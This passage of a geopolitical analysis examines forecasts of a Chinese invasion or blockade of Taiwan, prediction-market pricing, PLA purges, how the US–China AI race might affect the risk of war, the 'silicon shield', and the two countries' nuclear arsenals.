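| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus, 18 November 2025 | 90 people | before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus, 18 November 2025 | 90 people | before 2035 | 70% | 12% |

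The invasion forecasts differ by no more than about a factor of two when put on a common scale, though their headline numbers differ by more. All of them were made before the Chinese naval exercise of November 2026 and that month's meeting between Trump and Xi.

In a separate Metaculus forecast in November 2025, 59 people put the chance of China controlling at least half of Taiwan before 2030 at 13 per cent. This is less than half the 30 per cent chance given for an invasion, which suggests that forecasters expect most invasions to fail or to be still undecided by then. The comparison is rough because different groups made the two forecasts and China could also gain control without an invasion.

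### Why a constant yearly risk is doubtful

If the yearly risk stayed at 7 per cent, the chance of an invasion before 2035 would be 1 − 0.93^9.2, or about 49 per cent. The same calculation gives about 37 per cent if it starts from the short-term forecast of 10 per cent that Metaculus users gave three weeks later. A five-point change in the short-term forecast therefore changes the long-term one by about twelve points, even without any new information about the 2030s.

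Metaculus users expect the yearly risk of an invasion to fall over time. In July 2025 they put the chance of one at 5 per cent before 2026, 20 per cent before 2028, 30 per cent before 2030 and 41 per cent before 2035. If no invasion has happened yet, these forecasts imply a risk of about 8 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, 6.5 per cent in 2028 and 2029, and 3.4 per cent from 2030 to 2034. The 90 people who forecast a blockade gave a nearly constant yearly risk. Perhaps they think China could impose a blockade in any year but has only a limited time in which to invade, or the difference may simply reflect the different size and membership of the two groups.

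A falling risk would make sense if, as some analysts argue, China's best opportunity is in the late 2020s, after the PLA has its new ships and before Taiwan and the United States have finished rearming. But if the PLA is still far from ready and keeps improving, the risk should start low and rise, and the forecasts for the 2030s are too low compared with those for the next few years.

The curve can also fall even if the true risk stays the same, because each year without war is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether the true yearly risk is 2 per cent or 15 per cent, and thinks both equally likely. The forecast for the first year is the average, 8.5 per cent. After five years without war, the lower figure is about twice as likely as the higher one, and the forecast for the next year drops to 6.3 per cent.

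The risk of war probably also rises in short bursts. A failed blockade, a collision that kills sailors, or a move by Taipei towards formal independence could raise it to many times its usual level for a few months, which a yearly average doesn't show.

### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement between forecasts comes from their definitions. Seizing Kinmen would count on Polymarket but not on Metaculus, which requires an attempt on the main island. If the defenders sank a landing force in the strait, Polymarket would probably count it as an offensive that had begun, while Metaculus users could argue about whether China had deployed 1,000 soldiers "to Taiwan". When a Manifold user asked whether a massive and successful blockade would count, the answer was to ask Metaculus, whose wording seems to exclude a blockade because no troops would have landed. The invasion forecasts therefore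 all understate the risk to chip supplies, which a blockade could stop completely.

Much of the change in a forecast also comes from time passing. Metaculus users cut the chance of an invasion before 2028 from 20 per cent in July 2025 to 10 per cent in November. In July they had assigned five of those 20 points to the rest of 2025. By November nearly all of that period had passed without an invasion, which by itself would lower the forecast to about 16 per cent. The other six points came from a change of opinion or a change in who was forecasting.

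Polymarket traders put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2026 at 13 per cent in early January, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026), and at 7 per cent in May. If the monthly risk had stayed constant, the chance would still have dropped to about 9 per cent because less of the year remained, so most of the fall can be explained without reference to events.

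Betting money gives people a reason to be careful, but it also distorts prices when a bet takes a long time to pay out. If the price is 13 cents, someone who thinks the chance of an attack by the end of 2027 is 8 per cent can bet against it for 87 cents and expect to get back 92 cents on average about 17 months later, a return of 4 per cent a year. A savings account might pay about as much with no risk, so this person may not bet, and the price stays too high. There is also a downward bias, because a dollar won on the outbreak of a war between nuclear powers may not be worth much. Metaculus avoids both problems, but its users risk only their scores, and on the longest questions they may wait until 2035 to find out how they did.

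Thin trading makes prices easy to move, so a headline about rising odds of war may reflect trades by only one or two people. Only $16,400 changed hands on the 2027 contract in the day before Orrery recorded its price. Value The Markets calculated in *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan* that about $9,000 would have moved a shorter contract, ending on 30 June, by five percentage points. On the larger market for 2026, Asianet Newsable found one trader holding "yes" shares worth about $108,000.

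Inside information could in principle make the markets more accurate than the volunteers. *Prediction Market Odds* (Frances, 2026) describes an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective of more than 400,000 settled Polymarket bets. Large bets on outcomes priced below 35 per cent paid out 14 per cent of the time across the whole site, but 52 per cent in markets on military events. Some of these bettors almost certainly had inside information. American prosecutors have charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, and he has pleaded not guilty.

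This is a reason to watch for a sudden jump in the price of a Taiwan contract, but it has little bearing on the price of a contract for a date more than a year away. A Chinese officer who knew of an attack in advance would gain most by betting in the last days before it. Lusa notes that China does not allow such bets, so the officer would also have to break a ban.

In September 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that only 10 per cent of leading experts thought an invasion "probable" this decade, as McKinney reports. That figure is the share of experts who held this view, which is easily confused with the probability they gave an invasion. If every expert had put the chance at 30 per cent, none would have called it probable. The survey shows that few specialists expected an invasion, which is consistent with almost every number in the table.

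None of these forecasts covers whether the United States would fight. On the Metaculus figures, the chance of an invasion, a blockade or both before 2030 is between 40 per cent (the larger of the two forecasts) and 70 per cent (their sum). It is probably nearer 40, because an invasion would usually come with a blockade. If the United States had an even chance of fighting in either case, which is an invented figure, the chance of a war that it joins would be 20 to 35 per cent. That result depends mostly on the blockade forecast, which comes from only 90 people, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

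### Ships, generals and missiles

In November 2025, Metaculus users ranked China's new landing barges as the most important factor in forecasting an invasion. The barges are good evidence that China is serious about being able to land an army. They are weaker evidence of when it would invade, because a government that only wanted Taiwan to believe an invasion was coming would also build them.

The PLA's exercise of November 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Reuters' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) relies mainly on an anonymous senior Taiwanese security official, who said China had at one point massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region and simulated attacks on other militaries and on cities, including Taiwan's. A submarine also fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland.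 Ships from all three of China's coastal commands took part, which the official read as practice for operations across the western Pacific that go well beyond a blockade. By 13 November about 70 vessels remained within the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. China has said only that the aircraft carrier involved was on routine exercises aimed at no one.

Reuters' *Over 100 Chinese ships deployed in East Asia* described the deployment of late 2025 as the largest to date, exceeding the one in December 2024. But China usually holds its biggest drills late in the year, and one regional source called these "apparently just routine exercises". The number of ships close to Taiwan had not risen much. Such an exercise should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of an attack only to the extent that it is more likely before an attack than in an ordinary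 year. If China now holds one every autumn, that difference is small, and the exercise should barely change the estimate.

The growth in the PLA's exercises from year to year is more worrying than any one exercise, because the PLA gets better at moving a large fleet and everyone else gets used to seeing it. ASPI notes that China could disguise invasion preparations as a large joint exercise.

China did not announce the exercise, which if anything suggests pressure short of war. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that the silence seemed deliberate, because it let Beijing pressure Taiwan without a diplomatic backlash just before hosting a summit.

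The purge of the PLA's high command is the best evidence for a lower risk in the next year or two. On 24 January 2026 the authorities detained General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi controls the armed forces. Lusa reports that the accusations against him include corruption and leaking military secrets. The party had already expelled another vice-chairman, He Weidong, in October 2025. An invasion of Taiwan would be one of the most complicated military operations ever attempted, and Xi has good reason to wait because he has just removed the people who would run it. If the charges are even partly true, he may also doubt what his generals have told him about their equipment and readiness.

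Over a longer period the purge could make an invasion more likely. Zhang was one of the few senior Chinese officers who had fought in a war, and his successors will have seen what happens to generals who lose Xi's trust, so they may be slower to tell him that an invasion would fail. The new commanders will also learn their jobs. If the Taiwanese account of November's exercise is right, the PLA could already coordinate fleets from three commands ten months after Zhang's arrest. The purge probably moves some risk from 2026 and 2027 to later years and may not reduce the total much.

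Low American missile stocks, by contrast, are a reason to expect an earlier attack. American forces fired missiles at Iran in 2026 that can take years to replace, and until then they are not available for a war in the Pacific. If Chinese planners think the shortage is serious, they have a reason to act before it ends. Value The Markets made this argument in writing about a contract on a Chinese invasion by the end of June, but the contract was trading at 2.6 cents, so traders evidently did not expect Beijing to act that soon. The argument also depends on American munitions being what holds China back, but getting an army across 130 kilometres of water would be just as hard however few missiles the Americans had left.

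### Politics in Taipei, Beijing and Washington

China has less reason to fight if it expects to get what it wants without fighting. President Lai's party gained ground in Taiwan's local elections of November 2026, but local issues often decide such elections, so the result is a poor guide to the presidential election due in January 2028. If the Kuomintang wins that election, Beijing would have a government it could deal with. Another win for Lai's party would be its fourth in a row, and might persuade Xi that waiting doesn't work. Lai has also announced an extra $40 billion in defence spending, according to Reuters. That makes a later invasion harder, which gives China a small reason to invade sooner.

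Xi's recent statements have been mild. In his policy speech on Taiwan of 12 November 2026, he urged peaceful reunification and did not mention force, though the naval exercise was going on at the time.

A week later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year. Xi told him that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The two agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. According to Beijing, Trump also said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) explains that this is Washington's usual wording, and that China has long wanted the stronger word "opposes". On the public record, Trump conceded nothing new on Taiwan, though the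 White House had not issued its own account when the Chinese one appeared.

One plausible reading of a year of summits is optimistic. Xi is gaining ground through diplomacy and would be foolish to throw that away. Kuo Yu-jen, a professor at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, says in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) that China's aim was to drag things out and keep talking. If so, it is not about to invade. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told the state-backed Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Trump's approach to China had survived his party's midterm losses, which would give Beijing a reason to continue with diplomacy.

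The summits could weaken deterrence. Reuters reported in March that some Japanese officials fear Trump would soften his support for Taiwan in exchange for a trade deal and embolden Beijing. His administration announced a record $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025, but he held back a larger one a few months later. Japan has meanwhile become more likely to fight, or at least more willing to say that it might. American intelligence called Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about a Taiwan war a "significant shift" and expected China to punish Japan for them through 2026.

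For the next two years the optimistic reading seems better, because Beijing is getting talks, a trade truce and some American hesitation over arms while giving up almost nothing. But that reading depends unusually heavily on Trump. He says Xi promised him not to attack Taiwan while he is president, though Beijing has never confirmed this. Even if Xi made the promise and means to keep it, it expires in January 2029, a year after Taiwan elects its next president and well after the date by which Xi wanted his army to be ready.

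## Whether the AI race makes war more likely, and which would come first

China's leaders wanted Taiwan long before anyone worried about an AI race, and their political reasons still matter most. If Beijing came to believe that the United States was about to win the AI race for good, it might also attack Taiwan to cut off the chips behind the American lead. There is little sign that Beijing believes this now. A war over Taiwan's political status, starting before either government treats AI as decisive, seems more likely than a war over AI.

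### The argument for attacking early

A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Mike Gallagher applied the idea to Taiwan at a defence event in Indiana on 28 October 2026. According to World Journal's *美前議員示警* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, he said that Xi had an increasingly good reason to take the island even if it meant enormous losses. Gallagher argued that if the United States was far ahead in AI, Xi should see this as his moment to stop it, because he might never catch up later. Taking Taiwan, he said, would let China either control TSMC or put it out of action. He added that AI might be close to improving itself, which he thought could matter as much as the arrival of nuclear weapons in the 1940s. A month earlier, he had called Taiwan a single point of failure for the most important technology there is, and warned that Beijing might soon see more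 to lose in not taking it.

Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, replied the same evening that Taiwan was China's internal affair and that companies on both sides of the strait should cooperate more on semiconductors. Beijing would probably say this whatever it was planning, so the reply is weak evidence of its intentions.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) had already made a more careful version of the argument. The American lead in AI rests largely on chips from Taiwan, and export controls keep China from buying the best of them, so the gap in computing power could widen with each new generation. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Until it does, an attack on Taiwan would greatly slow American AI development, but the effect would shrink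 as plants opened elsewhere. A Chinese government that feared losing the race would therefore have a reason to attack while the effect was still large.

A rough inequality shows how much each part of this argument has to carry. Let L be China's loss if the United States wins the AI race for good, and d the amount by which an attack would lower the chance of that. Let B be the value of everything else Beijing would gain by fighting now rather than waiting, and C the expected cost of the war, including the cost of losing it. Attacking is better than waiting if

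d × L + B > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cut the chance of a final American victory in the AI race from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. If the war brought no other benefit, Beijing would have to consider defeat in the race more than ten times as bad as the war for an attack to be worthwhile. That is a lot to believe about a technology whose effects nobody knows yet. But the other benefits include unification, which the Communist Party has promised for decades. If Beijing already thought those benefits nearly outweighed the harm of a war, a small addition could be enough. AI is therefore unlikely to cause a war by itself, but it could lead a government that was already close to starting one to go ahead.

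The cost C is currently high. US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that an invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also point to China's weak property market, its youth unemployment and the PLA's lack of recent combat experience as reasons for Xi to wait.

### Whether Beijing expects to lose the race

For the AI race to push them towards war, Chinese leaders would have to believe both that AI can give one country a permanent advantage and that the United States will be that country. Outsiders are mostly guessing about whether they believe the first. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing may be betting that the excitement about AGI is overblown. China has concentrated on putting AI to use in fields such as robotics, and its researchers are trying approaches other than large language models, including some modelled on the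 brain. China would probably spend its money differently if its government expected superintelligence within a few years.

China's recent progress is also a reason for it to be patient, since a country that is a few months behind and closing the gap has no obvious need to risk a war. In the Council on Foreign Relations article of September 2026, Sherry Hsiao notes that most people measure the American lead in months, and that Chinese companies seemed to narrow it over the summer. Kimi K3, a model released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alarmed Washington and Wall Street.

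Computing power gives Beijing more cause for worry. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had too little computing power, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek delayed a model because it was short of chips. Good engineering can hide a shortage for a while, but perhaps not if the most capable systems need ten or a hundred times as much computing power. So Beijing could move from confidence to alarm fairly quickly, even if nothing changed in Taiwan.

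American politicians may make this more likely by saying that whoever wins in AI wins everything and that the United States is winning, because Chinese leaders hear it too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that such talk, together with export controls and rapid progress in American companies, could force Beijing to reassess. Gallagher, who is well connected, wants to deter an attack, but he also says in his speech that China may soon be unable to catch up.

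His comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't clearly support his conclusion. When the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union spied on the American programme and built its own bomb rather than start a war to end the monopoly. China could likewise respond to an American lead in AI by stealing models, smuggling chips and spending more at home, all of which would cost far less than an invasion.

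### Taking the factories or stopping them

Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Xi has tied his legacy to unification and would want the island even if it made no chips. American interest has grown with the industry. AMD's Helios system and Nvidia's competing system both depend on several Taiwanese firms, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño. Hsiao also doubts that China wants Taiwan for its factories, because Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign chip plants, which would make little sense if the government planned to capture and use them.

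This is a good objection to the idea that China would invade to seize TSMC, but a much weaker one to Gallagher's argument that China would gain even if TSMC merely stopped working. A government that wanted to deny TSMC's chips to the United States would first make sure that its own companies could manage without them. The proposed ban is therefore consistent with a plan to stop the factories, but it is just as consistent with a wish to help Huawei and avoid American sanctions, which seems the more likely explanation.

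Defences against the seizure of Taiwan's chip plants don't help much against an attack meant to deny chips to the Americans. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely if someone takes the plants by force. That makes capture pointless for a country that wants the chips, but disabling the machines would help a country that only wanted to cut off the American supply.

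Denial has a different weakness: it works slowly, because stopping TSMC would leave existing American data centres running. If AI systems were months away from improving themselves on chips already in place, an attack on Taiwan would probably come too late, and it might persuade Washington to put all its resources into one project. An attack would do more to hinder a breakthrough that was several years away and needed far more compute than anyone had installed. Gallagher's two warnings are therefore in tension, because the closer AI is to the turning point he describes, the less China could achieve by attacking a chip factory.

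### The silicon shield

Until recently, the usual view was that chips protect Taiwan. According to Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, some Taiwanese leaders claim that China won't invade because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will defend the island for the same reason. Defense Priorities adds that belief in this "silicon shield" has probably helped keep Taiwan's defence spending low. If so, the belief is dangerous even if it is partly true.

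An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth, because the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, whereas Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most. The claim about 1945 is not quite right, since President Truman was prepared to let the island fall in early 1950 and changed his mind when the Korean War began. But the American commitment is still older than TSMC. Chips can at most have strengthened that commitment and China's existing interest in avoiding a war.

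Export controls weaken the Chinese half of the shield, because China has much less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it is already barred from buying the island's best chips. China's domestic chip production also reduces what it would lose, though it still depends on some foreign machines and materials. Loosening the controls partly reverses their effect. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, and it later cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. These sales give China more to lose in a war, but they also help it build better AI.

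*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the shield works because several suppliers each control something nobody else can replace. The usual account credits the volume of trade between two countries, which the paper thinks does little to prevent war. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy trade with Europe, then found other customers. Oil, gas and farmland also give an attacker a reason to conquer territory, because they belong to whoever holds it. But an advanced chip factory is useless without machines from the Netherlands, optics from Germany, chemicals from Japan and software mostly from the United States. China would have captured none of these suppliers by landing in Taiwan. Pham and Scholten compare the arrangement to the Roman *testudo*, a formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

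The study behind the article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests the idea by examining which international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method of comparing cases to find combinations of conditions that regularly accompany a particular outcome. It compares trade in complex supply chains with ordinary trade, then examines semiconductors in more depth as a single case. The study finds that complex supply chains generally make conflict less likely to escalate, and that moving production home can make escalation more likely.

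This is some evidence for the mechanism, but only weak evidence of how strong the effect would be over Taiwan. A study of crises leaves out disputes that trade kept from becoming crises, and few past crises involved a product made in as few places as advanced chips. Governments that share supply chains also tend to share allies and political systems, which may explain part of the peace between them. The mechanism also mainly removes the reward for conquest, so it offers less protection against an attacker that would be content to see the factories idle. Such an attacker would still fear losing foreign supplies for its own chip industry, but export controls have already cut off some of the most valuable supplies, including the most advanced lithography machines.

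Pham and Scholten accept that this is happening. They cite Dale Copeland, a political scientist who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Broad export controls give China reason to doubt that it will, and they speed up its search for replacements. Pham and Scholten would prefer narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They admit that this advice depends on timing. Preserving interdependence is worth more than a temporary technological lead if the danger of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming decades, but the lead may be worth more if most of the danger falls in the next few years. The case for the lead is stronger because a working Chinese version of ASML's most advanced machine is unlikely before 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus expect the yearly risk of invasion to fall after 2030, which counts slightly against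 Pham and Scholten's advice.

Chip plants in the United States have opposing effects on the risk of war. They make attacking Taiwan a less useful way for China to slow American AI, because the attack would cause less disruption. But as Pham and Scholten point out, they also make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan. In the inequality, new plants reduce both d and C. If China's main motive were AI, the first effect would probably be larger and the plants would make war less likely. Since its main motive is unification, the second may well be larger. Pham and Scholten are comfortable with a TSMC factory in Arizona, which spreads the risk, but not with trying to copy the whole supply chain inside the United States.

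### Chips as a reason for the United States to fight

Taiwan's government is openly trying to give the United States more reason to defend it. In *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026, the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in the contest with China over AI. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that the State Department responded by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and welcoming another $100 billion of TSMC investment, which brings the company's total in the United States to $265 billion. Praising Taiwan as a trading partner does not commit the United States to defending it. Washington's Pax Silica initiative, a declaration on secure chip supply chains with 25 signatories, lists Taiwan only as a "Non-Signatory Participant". The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* nevertheless predicts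 that the initiative will make the American and Taiwanese economies more dependent on each other.

Taiwan has an interest in helping the United States build chip plants, but not so many that the United States no longer needs Taiwan. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution makes this point in UDN's *美國學者傅立門：沒台灣幫忙 亞利桑那晶片廠一片黑暗*. He thinks the Arizona factories would stop running without Taiwanese help, and that Taiwan is sensible enough not to spread production that widely.

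Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China's armed forces, views the same facts with suspicion. In *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) welcomes the investment as good for American industry and says that in theory it should also make the United States safer by reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers. But he fears that in practice it will look like a large bribe, meant to bind Washington to Taiwan so tightly that it has to send its forces. He does not think protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan is a reason to fight a nuclear-armed China near its own coast, over an outcome that matters far more to China than to most Americans.

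Kavanagh (2026) reaches a similar position in *A strategy for staying out* by considering the military balance. When the United States adopted strategic ambiguity in 1979, it could have defended Taiwan at a low cost. China's military build-up has since made intervention much more expensive and dangerous, so the policy now carries a serious risk of a great-power war.

The opposing argument is that losing Taiwan would be worse. *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, published in The Wall Street Journal in May 2026, calls the island the factory floor of American AI. It argues that a country determined to win the technological race can't let its main rival control the industry the race depends on.

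Goldstein's side of this argument is stronger once a war has begun. American forces might save Taiwan, but they would be unlikely to save its chip production, because the fighting and the loss of imported supplies would stop the plants even if the island held out. His case is harder to make before a war. Beijing is less likely to attack if it thinks the United States would fight for the chips, and an American government that publicly ruled out doing so would lose some of that deterrence. But the threat deters only if it looks real, and a government that has made it look real may find it very hard to back down.

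### Sabotage as an alternative to war

China could also try to stop an American AI project directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the great powers could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any state's dash for superintelligence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then openly attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Because every state would know that its project was vulnerable, none would expect to win by racing ahead. To make deterrence more stable, the paper proposes that states spell out what they would respond to and build their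 data centres away from cities.

If this kind of deterrence worked, China would have much less reason to attack Taiwan over AI. A successful cyberattack on a training run would take far fewer resources than an invasion, and it would disrupt compute already in use, which an attack on TSMC would not. But a developer could spread its training over many sites and keep copies of its models, so sabotage might delay it by only a few weeks. Taiwan's fabs would then look like a better target, because they can't be moved or quickly rebuilt.

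The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. A government can usually tell that someone has fired missiles at it, and it can retaliate with its own surviving missiles. To prevent a rival from reaching superintelligence, it has to notice in time that the rival is close, and nobody has agreed what "close" means. A government that feared acting too late might strike early, perhaps at a project that was no threat. A government under repeated cyberattack might also retaliate somewhere else, so sabotage meant to make war unnecessary could cause one. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions a published scenario in which China blockades Taiwan in 2034 because the United States has been attacking Chinese AI development online.

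### Which would come first

The same LessWrong post criticizes AI forecasters for usually treating a war over Taiwan as a consequence of AI. In the original *AI 2027* story, for instance, China considers an invasion or a blockade only in response to the American advantage in compute. This made some sense when many forecasters expected AI to take off in 2027, because little time remained for an unrelated war. Some *AI 2027* contributors have since moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s. The post therefore argues that there is a decent chance China attacks for its own political reasons before its leaders pay serious attention to AGI, and it asks forecasters to include this possibility or say plainly that they have left it out.

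Current AI forecasts vary widely. In an April 2026 update, the *AI 2027* forecasters expected an automated coder, an AI that could take over programming at a leading AI company, around 2028 to 2030. The median expert on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed that spring expected general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The two forecasts partly disagree and partly describe different events. An AI can write excellent code well before it outperforms nearly all professionals at every kind of desk work, which is roughly what the institute asked about. Neither event would necessarily be decisive, and any decisive years could begin some time after the first automated coder.

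Public forecasts imply a yearly invasion risk of roughly 5 to 11 per cent for the late 2020s. Counting from the start of 2027, the chance of an invasion before a given date is then as follows:

| If the decisive years begin in | Chance that an invasion comes first |
|---|---|
| mid-2028 | 7 to 16% |
| mid-2030 | 16 to 33% |
| 2050 | about 60% |

The last row assumes that the yearly risk falls as Metaculus users expected in July 2025, then stays at 3.4 per cent from 2030 onwards. Nobody can know the yearly risk in the 2040s, so the 60 per cent is mainly an illustration. The table also leaves out blockades and treats war and AI as independent, although a war would delay AI and an approaching breakthrough might provoke a war. Even so, someone who expects decisive AI by 2030 should think it will probably come before any invasion, while someone who expects it around 2050 should take seriously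 the possibility that a war will come first.

A war well before the decisive years of the AI race would delay those years for everyone, and the result would depend mostly on how fast each side rebuilt its chip supply. The guesses collected in the LessWrong post range from 20 months for other manufacturers to catch up with TSMC to perhaps 15 years of world processor production at the level of the early 2000s. If the recovery were short, the war might hardly affect who was ahead by the mid-2030s, but if it were long, the countries would in effect begin a new race in which their positions in 2026 counted for little.

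If war came during the decisive years, installed chips would matter more than new ones, because there would be no time to build factories. That would favour the United States as long as its data centres kept running. These years would also be the most dangerous time to fight, because each government would see the other's AI programme as a military threat. The post predicts secret crash programmes and even assassinations in these conditions, with little opportunity for AI safety research.

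A war after the decisive years of the AI race would probably not change who led. If one country had by then gained a lead that its rival couldn't undo, that lead might also decide the war over Taiwan or prevent it.

The preventive argument also depends on timing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see danger around 2027 and 2028, when the PLA's readiness deadline, a Communist Party congress and elections in Taiwan and the United States coincide with Silicon Valley's earliest forecasts for AGI. But if AGI arrived that early, cutting off new chips would do little to stop it. If it arrived in 2050, the United States would have had more than twenty years to build factories elsewhere, and attacking Taiwan might no longer stop it. The argument is strongest if Beijing expects decisive AI in the early or middle 2030s and attacks a few years before that, while American companies still depend on Taiwan. That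 dependence could last longer than the plans for Arizona suggest. Trump expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by 2029, but Hsiao doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference in time, given shortages of workers and water.

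## Why China or the United States might use nuclear weapons

In a war over Taiwan, the government most likely to use nuclear weapons first would be one that was losing the conventional fighting or feared it was about to lose its nuclear forces. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States has made no such promise. Either country could do terrible damage in retaliation, so both would have strong reasons to keep the war conventional. But the pressure to escalate would grow as the war went on, partly because of conventional attacks that neither side meant as nuclear threats.

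### The two arsenals

In January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 usable nuclear warheads and China about 620, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The two countries differ even more in readiness, because China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them. The table combines SIPRI's figures with those in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

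| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at air bases | 1,770 | perhaps 34 |
| Long-range missiles on land | 400, all in silos | 475 launchers, of which just over 300 may have missiles |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | about 20 |
| Weapons suited to regional use | 200 bombs, over half of them in Europe, and about 25 low-yield submarine warheads | about 100 warheads for DF-26 missiles |

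The warhead estimates for China are less independent than they look. The same two researchers lead the FAS and SIPRI counts, and they can reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, but FAS found no sign of loading on that scale in commercial satellite images. Without the silo warheads, the total would be closer to 460.

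Forecasts of growth are even less certain. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and said production had slowed, but still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) points out that an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035 has not appeared since the 2022 edition. To reach 1,000 by January 2030, China would have to add about 95 warheads a year, and the same pace would give it nearly 1,500 by January 2035. SIPRI counted only 20 new warheads in 2025, a gap that El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* also notes. At 20 a year, China would have 700 in January 2030 and 800 five years later.

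The supply of fissile material may also limit the size of China's arsenal. FAS thinks China has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but a much larger arsenal would need new production. By some estimates, two reactors under construction on the coast at Xiapu could produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. China says the reactors are for civilian use.

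Past forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 American military intelligence predicted that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but as late as 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) argues that recent forecasts have been too low, and quotes the general then in charge of American nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every estimate. A total between 700 and 1,000 warheads at the start of 2030 seems a reasonable guess, with a much wider range for 2035. President Trump said in November 2026 that China would catch up with the United States within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. Matching today's American stockpile by then would take about 280 new warheads a year,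 three times the pace needed to meet the Pentagon's forecast.

### What China's build-up changes

For decades China could not be sure it had a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with weapons that survived it. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, modelled attacks on China's older, smaller forces in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). He found that retaliation was far from assured, and that China relied on its enemies' doubts about whether a first strike would work.

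The new silos greatly increase the number of warheads such a strike would need. An attacker can see them on satellite images, but China is building about 350, and planners often assign two warheads to each silo in case one fails. That would take about 700 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on American ballistic missiles, and the United States would still have to deter Russia with the rest. This is part of what American strategists call the "two-nuclear-peer" problem. *Charting the New Nuclear Age*, from the Center for a New American Security, explores that problem through scenarios.

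Mobile missiles are harder to find because China can hide their launchers in tunnels across large mountain ranges. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from firing some of them in retaliation. China's submarines add less to its ability to retaliate for now. They are noisy by American standards, so China would probably keep them in protected waters near its coast. Even their newest missile, the JL-3, could not reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, though it could reach the country's north-west from the Bohai Sea, near Beijing.

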